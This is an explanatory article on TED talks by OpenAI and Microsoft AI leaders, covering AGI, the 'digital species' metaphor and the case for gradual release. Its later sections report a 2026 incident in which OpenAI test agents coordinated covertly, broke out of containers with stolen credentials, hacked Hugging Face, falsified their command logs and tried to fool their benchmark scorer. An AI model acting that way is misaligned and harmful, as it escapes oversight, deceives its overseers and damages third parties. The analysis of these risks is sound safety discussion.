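# TED talks by the leaders of frontier AI laboratories

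## Which AI lab leaders have spoken at TED, and in what circumstances?

TED is an American nonprofit that stages conferences and publishes the talks free online. Four AI industry leaders spoke at its conferences between April 2023 and April 2025: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Each spoke to a general audience about what AI is, how capable it may become and what could go wrong.

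A frontier AI laboratory is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly any intellectual task a person can, although the speakers differ on what qualifies. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as browsing, running code or buying things. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

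OpenAI was a frontier laboratory throughout this period. Microsoft was less clearly one, since its Copilot assistant ran largely on OpenAI's models in April 2024. Suleyman's standing as a laboratory leader came more from the two AI companies he had co-founded earlier, DeepMind and Inflection.

### TED and TEDAI

TED began in 1984 as a small conference in Monterey, California, devoted to technology, entertainment and design. According to Jones in *We're way past peak TED Talk*, Chris Anderson bought it for $14 million in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and turned it into a charity. Anderson still headed TED during all four appearances and questioned three of the speakers himself. In October 2025, TED named Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, and Logan McClure Davda as his successors (TED, 2025).

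The main conference took place in Vancouver in these years and covered subjects from ocean conservation to comedy. TED's own staff choose its speakers. TEDAI is a separate conference on AI alone. TED's *Upcoming Events* lists it in the Insight Series, a group of events that outside curators organise in collaboration with TED. Sam and Walter De Brouwer ran the San Francisco edition, and Alina Nikolaou leads the one in Vienna.

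The live audiences also differ. TEDAI San Francisco advertised in 2025 that 68 per cent of its community were founders, investors or senior executives. If the 2023 audience was similar, Sutskever, the only one of the four to speak at TEDAI, spoke mostly to business people in the room, though the video was public.

In a classic TED talk, the speaker decides what to cover, prepares the wording in advance and takes no questions. In an interview, Anderson picks the subjects and can return to a point when an answer does not satisfy him. Brockman and Suleyman each gave a prepared talk and then took questions.

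| Speaker | Post at the time | Event | Date | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, OpenAI | TED2023 | April 2023 | Talk, then questions | 30 minutes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | TEDAI 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Talk only | 12 minutes |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | TED2024 | April 2024 | Talk, then questions | 22 minutes |
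| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive, OpenAI | TED2025 | 11 April 2025 | Interview | 47 minutes |

### What was happening around each talk

Brockman spoke less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and about a month after it released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Thousands of people, including many AI researchers, had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* describes almost two thousand people in a dark room who were "a little anxious" rather than enthusiastic, as TED audiences usually are. In *The Inside Story of ChatGPT's Astonishing Potential*, Brockman demonstrated ChatGPT features that the public could not yet use. Two prominent critics, Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke after him on the same stage.

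TED recorded Sutskever's talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* (2023), on 17 October 2023, when he led research at OpenAI and sat on its board. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) describes him as "one of the architects behind the GPT models". Exactly a month after the recording, the board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part within days, and Altman was chief executive again within a week.

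TED published the video during the dispute, with a note that it was recorded "just weeks before the management shakeup". The leaders of OpenAI were therefore in open conflict when viewers heard Sutskever predict that rival laboratories would cooperate on safety. The talk contains no hint of the dispute. Three of the four speakers were parties to it, which may affect how they describe OpenAI's decision-making.

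Suleyman had been in his post at Microsoft for about a month when he gave his talk, which in effect introduced him to the public in the new role. He had co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and later Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff and licensed Inflection's technology, but did not buy the company. In *What Is an AI Anyway?*, Suleyman (2024) proposed that people think of AI as a new digital species, then took questions from Anderson.

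When Altman came to Vancouver a year later, the mood had soured, at least among artists and writers. In March 2025 OpenAI had released an image generator that huge numbers of people used to turn their photographs into imitations of the Japanese studio Ghibli's animation. AI was a main theme of the conference, and WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) notes that speakers expressed both favorable and critical views. Several critics spoke before Altman. One of them, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, showed the audience a talk that ChatGPT had written in her style and objected that she had never consented.

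Anderson began the interview with things he had made using OpenAI's tools, including a cartoon in which Charlie Brown thinks of himself as an AI. He praised the cartoon, then said "this looks like IP theft", since OpenAI had no agreement with the Peanuts estate. When the audience applauded, Altman told them, "You can clap about that all you want." The full exchange is in The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025), which is unofficial and contains wording errors, such as "GPT4.0" for the model GPT-4o.

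Altman argued that people have always built on one another's creative work, that outright copying is already off limits, and that the hard question is how much inspiration is too much. He said OpenAI's image tool refused requests for the style of a living artist but accepted requests for the style of a studio or a movement. Anderson suggested paying a share of subscription revenue to anyone a user names in a prompt. Altman answered that a musician could never work out how much of a new song came from each song heard in childhood. Anderson pointed out that his proposal covered only people the user had named. Altman then said that a scheme in which artists opt in and earn revenue would be "a good thing to explore", but he promised nothing more.

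The speakers' later careers are relevant to interpreting their talks. After the crisis of November 2023, Altman returned to OpenAI as chief executive and Brockman as president. TED Radio Hour's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*, a radio version of the 2025 interview, still introduces Altman as the company's chief executive. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared product is safe superintelligence. He became its chief executive in July 2025. Suleyman is still Microsoft's AI chief.

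### How far the format tests a claim

All four speakers had a commercial interest in AI. *What is AI anyway?*, on Microsoft AI's website, reproduces Suleyman's talk above an invitation to "explore open roles" at the company. Brockman's demonstration previewed forthcoming features. Altman used part of an answer about OpenAI's unreleased models to recommend ChatGPT's new memory function, which had launched the day before. These interests don't make what the speakers said false, and people who run laboratories know things that outsiders do not. But the speakers had strong reasons to present the technology as both momentous and responsibly managed, and listeners can expect them to do so whether or not it is true.

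Sutskever also had only 12 minutes, in which he explained what AI is, gave three reasons for entering the field, described the future of medicine, raised the possibility that AGI might "go rogue" and argued that people would rise to the challenge. That left about two minutes a subject, with no room for data or a specialist's objections, and nobody on stage could ask him about either.

The interviews were somewhat more informative. Anderson got a concrete account of OpenAI's policy on artists because he refused to accept the first answer. He also drew out some business information by accident. When Altman said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, Anderson mentioned hearing backstage that something had doubled in a few weeks. Altman replied that he had said so privately. Anderson apologised and offered to cut the remark, since TED edits its videos.

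Late in the interview, Anderson read Altman a question that an OpenAI model had written, about who had given him the moral authority to reshape the future of the species. Altman turned the question back, asking how Anderson would answer it in his place, and the conversation moved on to Altman's reputation and values. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman at TED 2025* (2025) called this the most uncomfortable AI interview of the year, though Anderson also said that he used ChatGPT every day and closed by telling Altman that everyone in the hall would be cheering him on to do the right thing.

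Even a hostile interviewer could not have checked some of the answers. For example, Altman said OpenAI was not secretly keeping a conscious model or one capable of improving itself. His denial is now on the record and later events may contradict it, but confirming it would require access to OpenAI's systems. The talks are therefore good evidence of what these four people were willing to say in public on a given date, but much weaker evidence about the technology, especially where nobody asked a follow-up question.

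Critics had less time than the executives. In TED's playlist *Artificial intelligence*, Altman's interview runs 47 minutes and Brockman's appearance 30, compared with 14 for Marcus and under 11 for Yudkowsky. This is partly because the critics' talks mostly lack questioning. The order of speakers also affected whether the executives could respond. In 2023 Marcus and Yudkowsky spoke after Brockman, who had no chance to reply to them. In 2025 Anderson asked Altman about warnings given earlier in the week by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, about agents, and the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, about a race between companies.

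### Other appearances by laboratory leaders

Two founders of Google DeepMind's predecessor, DeepMind, have also spoken at TED. Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use, appeared at the same TEDAI conference as Sutskever in October 2023, but in conversation with Anderson. In *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023), Legg describes a system with human-like intelligence, far more capable than the AI of the day, and discusses how to build it safely. That month he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about an even chance of AGI by 2028, a forecast he had held for more than a decade. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, spoke with Anderson at TED2024, where Suleyman gave his talk. They mainly discussed AI as a tool for science, including AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

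Altman's interview appears to be the last time the head of a frontier laboratory spoke at a TED event. The advance line-up for TEDAI San Francisco in October 2025 included a researcher from Elon Musk's xAI and the chief executives of smaller developers such as Stability AI and Writer. The San Francisco conference did not return in 2026, according to an event listing, *TEDAI Vienna 2026*. The Vienna conference went ahead on its own that October. The past speakers TED advertises for Vienna include senior researchers from the big laboratories, such as Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI.

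TED2026, held in Vancouver in April 2026, had 99 speakers and performers, and AI was a frequent topic. TED's reports on the last four days, *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), *Health, wealth and AI* (2026), *Wonder in a complex world* (2026) and *Au revoir* (2026), mention no head of a frontier laboratory. Jump Associates' *Lessons from TED 2026* (2026), an account by a consultant who has attended for twenty years, also names none among the technology executives it lists. Those it does list include executives from the driverless-taxi company Waymo and from Reddit, as well as Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI agent OpenClaw.

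The speaker closest to being a laboratory leader was Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who joined Anthropic's board in 2025. He gave an interview about his career and the use of AI in education.

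## What did they say AI is, and when did they expect AGI?

Suleyman spent his whole talk on what AI is. Sutskever described AI in one sentence as "digital brains inside large computers", and Brockman compared training ChatGPT to teaching a "child machine", an idea from Alan Turing. Altman discussed why OpenAI had no agreed definition of AGI. Sutskever, Suleyman and Altman avoided giving a date for AGI, though Suleyman estimated when one of its dangers would need attention.

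### The "new digital species"

Suleyman (2024) began with a breakfast conversation. His six-year-old nephew, Caspian, was playing with the chatbot Pi and asked what an AI was. Suleyman replied that it was clever software that had read most of the open internet and could talk about anything. "So like a person then?" Caspian asked. Suleyman knew the stock answers, such as that AI is a general-purpose technology like printing or steam, but he found them defensive and better suited to a policy seminar.

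He then explained why he had stopped calling AI a tool. A tool, as he used the word, is entirely under human control, whereas AI systems talk, see, remember, show personality, reason to some extent, make simple plans and act on their own if people let them. Calling AI mainly maths or code, he argued, is like calling humans mainly carbon and water, which is true but misses the point. He suggested thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species" but warned against taking this too literally.

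Suleyman expected everyone to have a personal AI with near-perfect IQ and exceptional emotional intelligence. He thought the larger change would come when these AIs developed "actions quotient", or AQ, his term for the ability to get things done in the digital and physical world. Developers now sell this ability as "agents". He also expected every company, town and building to have its own AI, and people to treat AIs as colleagues, friends and partners.

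At the end, Suleyman withdrew the species metaphor. He said that developers make AI out of what people have already created, so it reflects humanity and in that sense "isn't a new species at all". The next time Caspian asked what AI is, Suleyman would answer "all of us". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. If AI reflects humanity, it presumably reflects deceit and cruelty too, but he listed only empathy, kindness, curiosity and creativity. He did say that developers must choose to build those qualities in, but that is a goal rather than a description of what AI is.

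### The figures behind the talk

To support his claim about the pace of change, Suleyman said that Inflection 2.5, his previous company's last model, used five billion times more computation than the DeepMind system that had mastered Atari games about ten years earlier. He described this as growth of ten times a year. That is close to the actual rate of about 9.3 times a year, at which computation doubles in under four months.

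The choice of models exaggerates the trend, though. The Atari system was a small research project even for its time, whereas Inflection 2.5 was the flagship of a well-funded company. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of one million to ten million over a decade, far below five billion.

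Suleyman also said that a person who read 24 hours a day for a whole life would get through eight billion words, while the most advanced AIs were trained on more than eight trillion in a month. That month of training equals about a thousand lifetimes of non-stop reading, assuming an 80-year life and an ordinary reading speed of about 190 words a minute. Suleyman offered this as a sign of how powerful the systems are, but it also shows how inefficiently they learn, since people learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of that text.

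### Suleyman's predictions, two and a half years on

When Anderson asked what most kept him up at night, Suleyman said that language models had caused very little identifiable harm so far, but that this might not last. He picked out two capabilities to watch, autonomy, which he called a threshold beyond which the risk to society increases, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors. He thought it would be "a good five to 10 years" before people had to confront recursive self-improvement, which means 2029 at the earliest.

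Anderson then pressed him on the metaphor, asking whether a problem could develop within an hour, since a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds. Suleyman said that was "really not true". He saw no evidence that anyone was near an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so fast that people cannot keep up. He said AI would replicate itself only if engineers designed that ability in and made too little effort to design it out, and he thought they should not give AI that ability at all.

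Later events have supported the warning about autonomy. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents try to maximise their score on a benchmark. Each agent was supposedly sealed in its own container, but the agents built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break out onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also falsified records of the commands they had run.

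Suleyman's estimate of at least five years for recursive self-improvement now looks too long. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it already helps to build its successors. People still direct that research, and Suleyman had in mind a stricter version, in which a model rewrites its own code with no human in control. But he was estimating when people would have to face the problem, and they are already facing it less than three years later.

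He was right that nothing like Anderson's one-hour catastrophe was close. New capabilities still arrive over weeks and months, with successive models. His broader claim, that there was no evidence that an intelligence explosion was anywhere near, is weaker than it was in 2024, because AI that speeds up AI research is the first step in such an explosion. It is unclear whether that process will accelerate or run into shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas.

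The best evidence on self-replication is indirect. In Suleyman's account of the Hugging Face break-in, agents coordinated, deceived and escaped, but none copied itself. The incident still undermines his earlier reasoning. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he dismissed the fear that deception or runaway self-improvement could appear "without design intent", arguing that developers must first build systems with memory, goals and ways of learning. OpenAI built capable agents and gave them a goal, but it did not design them to falsify their records.

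The ability to self-replicate could arise in the same way. To copy itself, a model needs access to its own files and to a powerful enough computer, and it must be able to move the files and start a program. Those last two tasks are ordinary computer work, and agents that can steal credentials may be able to get the access. Suleyman's advice to design models without this ability therefore looks sounder than his confidence that it would not emerge by accident.

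### Is AI usefully thought of as a species?

In *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, Chris McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, argues that the metaphor is premature because it suggests a self-determination that AI lacks. McKay considers the systems very sophisticated tools, since they have no desires of their own and operate within limits that people set. McKay also asks how people would feel about keeping another species under their control. That question troubles people only if they think AI has interests, and Suleyman had given no reason to believe it does.

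The metaphor also makes AI's development sound inevitable. Suleyman's history ran from the first microbes through stone axes to computers, with AI as the next wave. But unlike the evolution of a species, the training and sale of each AI system is a company's decision. The metaphor obscures who is responsible when something goes wrong, because a species has no manufacturer who may have to pay for the harm it does. McKay similarly objects to Suleyman's claim that developers were building a new continent "from scratch", since they had trained their models on the work of artists and writers who often had not consented.

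Suleyman's reply, in the talk itself, was that thinking of AI as a species leads people to ask what limits to impose and which kinds of AI to allow. The interview partly supports him, because Anderson's question about copying came straight from the metaphor and led Suleyman to say clearly that developers should not build self-replicating AI. McKay accepts that the idea is useful as a provocation. The Hugging Face break-in has also made it less comfortable to describe AI as a "tool" than it was in 2024.

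But people can discuss the same limits without the metaphor by asking how much access a company gave its agents, who was supervising them and whether anyone could stop them. These questions are a better starting point for setting rules because they help identify someone who is accountable.

### Suleyman's later views

By August 2025 Suleyman was worried that people would mistake AI for a living thing. He used the term "seemingly conscious AI" for a system that shows every outward sign of consciousness but has no inner experience. He thought developers could build one within two or three years, largely from existing technology. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, apparent motives and the freedom to act, and it would also claim to have experiences. He expected that many people would then demand rights for it, and that nobody could easily prove them wrong.

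Suleyman had presented several of these features as attractions in his TED talk, where he looked forward to AIs as kind, empathetic friends. In 2025 he still wanted to build AI companions, but ones that never claimed to have feelings and that occasionally broke the illusion of being a person. "We must build AI for people; not to be a person," he wrote. He insisted that seemingly conscious AI would arise only if someone engineered it. Francesca Rossi of IBM disagreed. She argued that developers may add language, memory and empathy separately because each is useful, and end up with a system that seems conscious. Rossi's account fits the industry's incentives better, and Suleyman himself wrote that these capabilities would be valuable to billions of people.

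Suleyman has since made human control the basis of Microsoft's public position. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company aims to build very advanced AI that works within limits, not an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand and must count any breach of the code as a failure. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide models from 2027.

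Two days after the draft appeared, Suleyman criticized how a rival laboratory, Anthropic, trains its model Claude. The training uses a document that Anthropic calls a constitution, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. Suleyman objected that this is circular, because Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its own moral status and may then take that uncertainty as evidence. He also argued that consciousness is probably biological, and that a model that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

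He repeated the last point on a podcast shortly before December. When asked whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does, he answered, "Not while I'm around," and called the idea "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) notes that he was objecting to a training choice, not responding to any finding that Claude has experiences.

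The point about circularity is good, but it applies to Microsoft too. If a company trains a model to deny being conscious, the denial is no better as evidence than Claude's doubt. The claim about control is plausible but largely untested. Suleyman's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had believed they had rights. But the incident shows that agents can escape control without that belief. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to oppose rights for AI, since it sells AI systems and needs to be free to alter them or switch them off.

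Suleyman's policy views have been mostly consistent. In 2024 he already wanted developers to approach autonomy carefully and avoid self-replication, and he never said that AI was conscious. But his description of AI has changed. At TED he said that reducing AI to maths missed the point. By 2026 he was calling models "internally hollow" and arguing, as TechSpot reports, that a matrix multiplication contains nothing that could feel pain. These positions are compatible, since the first was about what AI can do and the second is about what it feels. Still, an audience that took his advice in 2024 would have been more ready to believe what he now warns against. He still uses the species metaphor, but now as a warning. He writes that training models to think they may be conscious would create "a synthetic species" that people could not control.

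### What would count as AGI?

The speakers set different tests for AGI, and none of them attached a forecast to it.

| Speaker | What would count as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, October 2023 | AI that people can teach to do anything a person can do | "The day will come" |
| Suleyman, April 2024 | No definition | No date; mentions paths of 10, 20 or 30 years for AI in general |
| Altman, April 2025 | No fixed definition; might accept AI that can do any knowledge work at a computer | No date |

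Sutskever's test for AGI is whether a system can learn. A system could qualify before it had mastered any particular job, as long as people could teach it the job. He also described AGI as the point at which computers become smarter than people. This is a stricter standard, but he treated the two as the same. He said that the "digital brains" of 2023 were far less capable than human ones, but that their strange gaps in ability were temporary.

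In his 2025 TED interview, Altman joked that ten OpenAI researchers would give 14 definitions of AGI. Anderson found this worrying, since building AGI safely was the company's mission. Altman replied that models would keep improving smoothly, well past all the different points at which people would call them AGI. He thought making systems safe at every stage mattered more than agreeing on when AGI had arrived.

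This is partly right, because any line drawn across gradual progress is partly arbitrary. But OpenAI's own 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also ties commitments to AGI, and without an agreed definition the company has more freedom to decide when they apply. Altman has since moved on to "superintelligence", which is no easier to define. At an OpenAI event in April 2026, he discussed a policy blueprint that, according to a speaker there, "talks a lot about superintelligence".

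### The abilities Altman said were missing

When Anderson asked why ChatGPT did not already count as AGI, Altman said that it could not learn continuously and get better at things it was bad at, discover new science, or do every job that a person does at a computer.

AI can now make discoveries, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts in which one of its models solved, or made progress on, a range of mathematics problems. In 2025 Altman had expected progress against disease first and physics later, and did not mention mathematics. Mathematics probably came first partly because researchers can check a proof without running an experiment.

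Computer-based work is harder to judge. Altman's example was an assistant that could take on a task from someone's job, search the internet, call people, look through files and finish it. OpenAI's Dots agents come close, since they can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. Models also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These abilities cover a great deal of office work, but Altman's standard was any knowledge work, and an agent that can use someone's email account may still be unreliable at much of that person's job.

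Continuous learning has the weakest evidence of the three. ChatGPT's memory lets it recall what a user has told it, which is different from getting better at a skill. The Hugging Face agents pooled their discoveries and used them to plan further experiments, but they kept that knowledge in shared messages, and nothing in Suleyman's account suggests that the underlying model changed. Large improvements still come mainly from developers training new models. This matters less for Sutskever's definition than for Altman's, because Sutskever required only that people be able to teach the system, and retraining is one way to teach it.

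## Does releasing AI early make it safer?

Brockman and Altman both told TED audiences that AI becomes safer when companies release it early and in steps. Under this policy, called iterative deployment, a company releases successively stronger models to the public and uses what it learns to make the next ones safer. Brockman presented the policy in 2023 mainly as a plan, and by 2025 Altman was defending it mainly by pointing to OpenAI's record. In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, a kind of failure that neither man had discussed on stage.

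### Brockman's demonstration

Brockman spent much of his talk showing ChatGPT using other software. He asked it to suggest a meal for after the conference and draw a picture of it, which it did using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. It then saved the idea, sent the ingredients to the grocery service Instacart and drafted a tweet. Brockman did not specify the tool for most of these steps. He stressed that a person could inspect each action, and the tweet went out only after he approved it. "We're the manager," he told the audience, in the transcript reprinted by *跟TED演讲学英文*, a study page for Chinese learners of English.

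Brockman then explained how OpenAI had trained the system. Turing had proposed his "child machine", which would learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments, because he thought nobody could write out rules for intelligent conversation. OpenAI's version has two steps. First, the model practises predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of internet text. This teaches it more than grammar, since predicting the answer to a maths problem means solving it. Second, the model gives several answers to a request and people rate which is better. Brockman said these ratings reinforce the whole process behind an answer, which lets the model apply the lesson to new requests.

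Brockman's example came from Khan Academy. When OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to the school, the model accepted students' wrong arithmetic. Sal Khan spent 20 hours giving feedback alongside OpenAI's staff, and over a couple of months they taught the model to correct students. An outsider had found the fault, and it had done little damage. But GPT-4 had been public for only a month when Brockman spoke, so this work must have begun before its release. The example therefore supports testing with outsiders more than it supports public release.

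Brockman also described a problem with feedback. A parent who checks only the floor of a child's bedroom may be teaching the child to stuff toys in the closet. As AI takes on harder work, such as summarising a book, people will struggle to tell whether it has done the job or only appears to have. He proposed using AI to help check the work. On stage, GPT-4 first gave the time between two blog posts as two months, then searched the web for the dates and corrected the figure to two months and one week.

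The next demonstration showed why people still had to pay attention. ChatGPT charted about 167,000 AI research papers by year, and the line fell sharply in 2023. Brockman had to point out that the year was not over. He caught the mistake because it was obvious, but some mistakes will be harder to notice.

### The case for gradual release

When Anderson asked how OpenAI could call its approach responsible, Brockman gave an argument with three premises:

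1. A company that builds in secret until its system is very powerful must get safety right without having seen the system in use.
2. Weaker systems do less harm, and people can see that harm and correct it before stronger systems arrive.
3. Chips and algorithms keep improving whatever one company does. If nobody combines them, an "overhang" builds up, meaning capability that could be built from existing parts but has not been. Whoever finally builds it then has a very powerful system that nobody has had time to adjust to.

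He concluded that gradual release was the only alternative he could see to building in secret, but a company can also give a new model to outside testers or hold it back while it studies the risks. OpenAI did some of this. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded around the start of September 2026, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 finished training about six months before its release.

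Brockman cited GPT-3, an earlier language model, as evidence that early harms are small. OpenAI had feared that people would use it mainly to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common abuse was "Viagra spam". The example shows that developers can learn things from real use that they don't learn from internal debate. It also shows that OpenAI misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3, and it could underestimate other dangers.

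The overhang argument explains why one company's restraint might achieve little. But it depends on chips and algorithms improving regardless, and ChatGPT itself sped up the industry. Anderson raised this on stage, saying he had understood that OpenAI began as a check on big companies, able to slow the field down if necessary. Instead, he said, ChatGPT's release had left Google and Meta scrambling to catch up, and critics complained that it was forcing them to launch products without proper guardrails. Brockman did not dispute this. He said that OpenAI would not always get things right, and that the alternative of developing AI in secret had always terrified him. But releasing early only makes AI safer if companies have time to learn from one model before they launch the next, and they have less time if a release starts a race.

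Brockman also offered some reassurance about surprises by saying that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. He called this science young, and he also said that ChatGPT could add two 40-digit numbers but often failed to add a 40-digit number to a 35-digit one. A forecast of an overall score would not reveal that gap, and would reveal even less about what a model might do to obtain the score. OpenAI also could not predict how people would respond. Brockman told Stratechery that he had not expected ChatGPT to take off as it did, partly because the company had been paying about 200 people to test it.

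### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, spoke later in the same session. He accepted that people could probably learn to align such a system if they had unlimited time and attempts, as scientists usually assume they do. But he argued that a method that worked on weaker systems might fail for the first time on one smarter than its makers, and then nobody would be alive to correct it.

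Small mistakes may not prepare a company for large ones. A hundred safe releases are useful evidence about the next one only if the next system would fail in similar ways. Brockman said that even nuclear weapons look like a smooth increase in capability over time, but harm can rise suddenly even when capability grows smoothly. A model only slightly better at hacking than its predecessor may be the first that can escape from a sandbox, the sealed computing environment where developers test it.

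Even if Yudkowsky is right, early release has some use, because some failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. The strength of his argument depends on whether a dangerous system would first show warning signs that people could recognise and act on, and he thought people could not count on that.

### Altman's appeal to the record

At TED in 2025, Anderson asked Altman how many people had left OpenAI's safety team and why. Altman did not know the number. He said there were different views about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record, adding that about 10 per cent of the world now used its systems "a lot".

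Altman's figure of ten per cent of the world's population would be more than 800 million people, but he had earlier mentioned 500 million weekly users, which is about 6 per cent. He may have been rounding up or thinking of a newer figure, since he said that usage was growing very fast. The number of users measures popularity and is little evidence about the dangers he named himself, which were new biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving models that escape control.

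Anderson replied that the track record wasn't the issue when the technology's power was growing exponentially. He asked whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. Altman agreed that this was important, but said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Anderson had the stronger argument, because years of safe chatbots are good evidence about chatbots but weaker evidence about systems that act on their own. Altman himself said agents would bring a whole category of new problems.

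Feedback from users can also lead a company to loosen its safeguards. Altman said OpenAI had made its new image generator more permissive about violent or offensive pictures because users disliked the old restrictions and the company could not point to real-world harm. That may have been the right decision, but users quickly complain about restrictions that annoy them, while people harmed by someone else's use of a product may never contact the company.

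Altman called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced". Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an early OpenAI agent, but stopped when it required his credit card. Altman compared this to the early days of online shopping, when people were afraid to type card numbers into a website. He said that "a good product is a safe product" and thought the market would push companies towards safety, because nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account.

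The argument works for harm to customers, because they can take their money elsewhere, but it is much weaker for harm to anyone else. Anderson gave the example of someone telling an agent to spread hatred of some group, and the agent copying itself everywhere to do so. In reply, Altman cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards they trigger.

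### Pandora's box and the red button

Anderson put a thought experiment to each man. He asked Brockman whether he would open a box that very probably held something glorious for his family and everyone else, but had a 1 per cent chance of releasing unimaginable evils. He asked Altman whether he would press a red button that would probably give his baby son an extraordinary life, but had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the child.

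Both refused the gamble and denied that it described their work. Brockman said "absolutely not" and then raised a different question. Soon after OpenAI's founding, he had asked himself whether he would rather have Pandora's box arrive in five years or in 500. He had felt that 500 was obviously better because it would give people more time to get it right. But he thought that nobody really had that choice, since the whole industry was moving, and that developers should therefore proceed in small steps.

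Altman said that he would not press the button "in the literal case", and that he did not feel he was doing so with his work. He said he had cared about not destroying the world before he became a father.

Brockman gave the better answer because he identified a real difference. A company can release a weak model, watch what happens and stop, but nobody can half-open a box. Releasing AI gradually reduces the risk only if the company notices trouble and stops in time. Altman described his feelings, which don't show how likely disaster is. Neither man said what he thought the real probability of disaster was, although the force of both thought experiments depends on it.

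### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 exposed a gap in the case for gradual release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces how about 700 of the agents that had been sharing messages joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the software scoring their test worked so they could fool it. Brockman had described similar behavior in 2023 with his example of the toys in the closet. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine, so the investigation does not cover the company's response.

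Public release had little to do with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Withholding the model from the public did not protect Hugging Face, and customers could not have punished OpenAI for a product it was not selling.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had partly anticipated this by requiring safeguards before release for models at the "High" level of capability, and during development too for those at the "Critical" level. After the break-in, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond that framework.

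Anderson had asked in 2025 whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. In this case, OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were hacking Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, and OpenAI discovered it nine days later, on 20 July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

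Still, the damage was limited, and OpenAI did learn from the attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing systems. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which now uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. AI does much of the monitoring, as Brockman had expected. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a warning supports Brockman's expectation that early failures would teach people something, but the possibility that no more warnings will come is close to Yudkowsky's fear.

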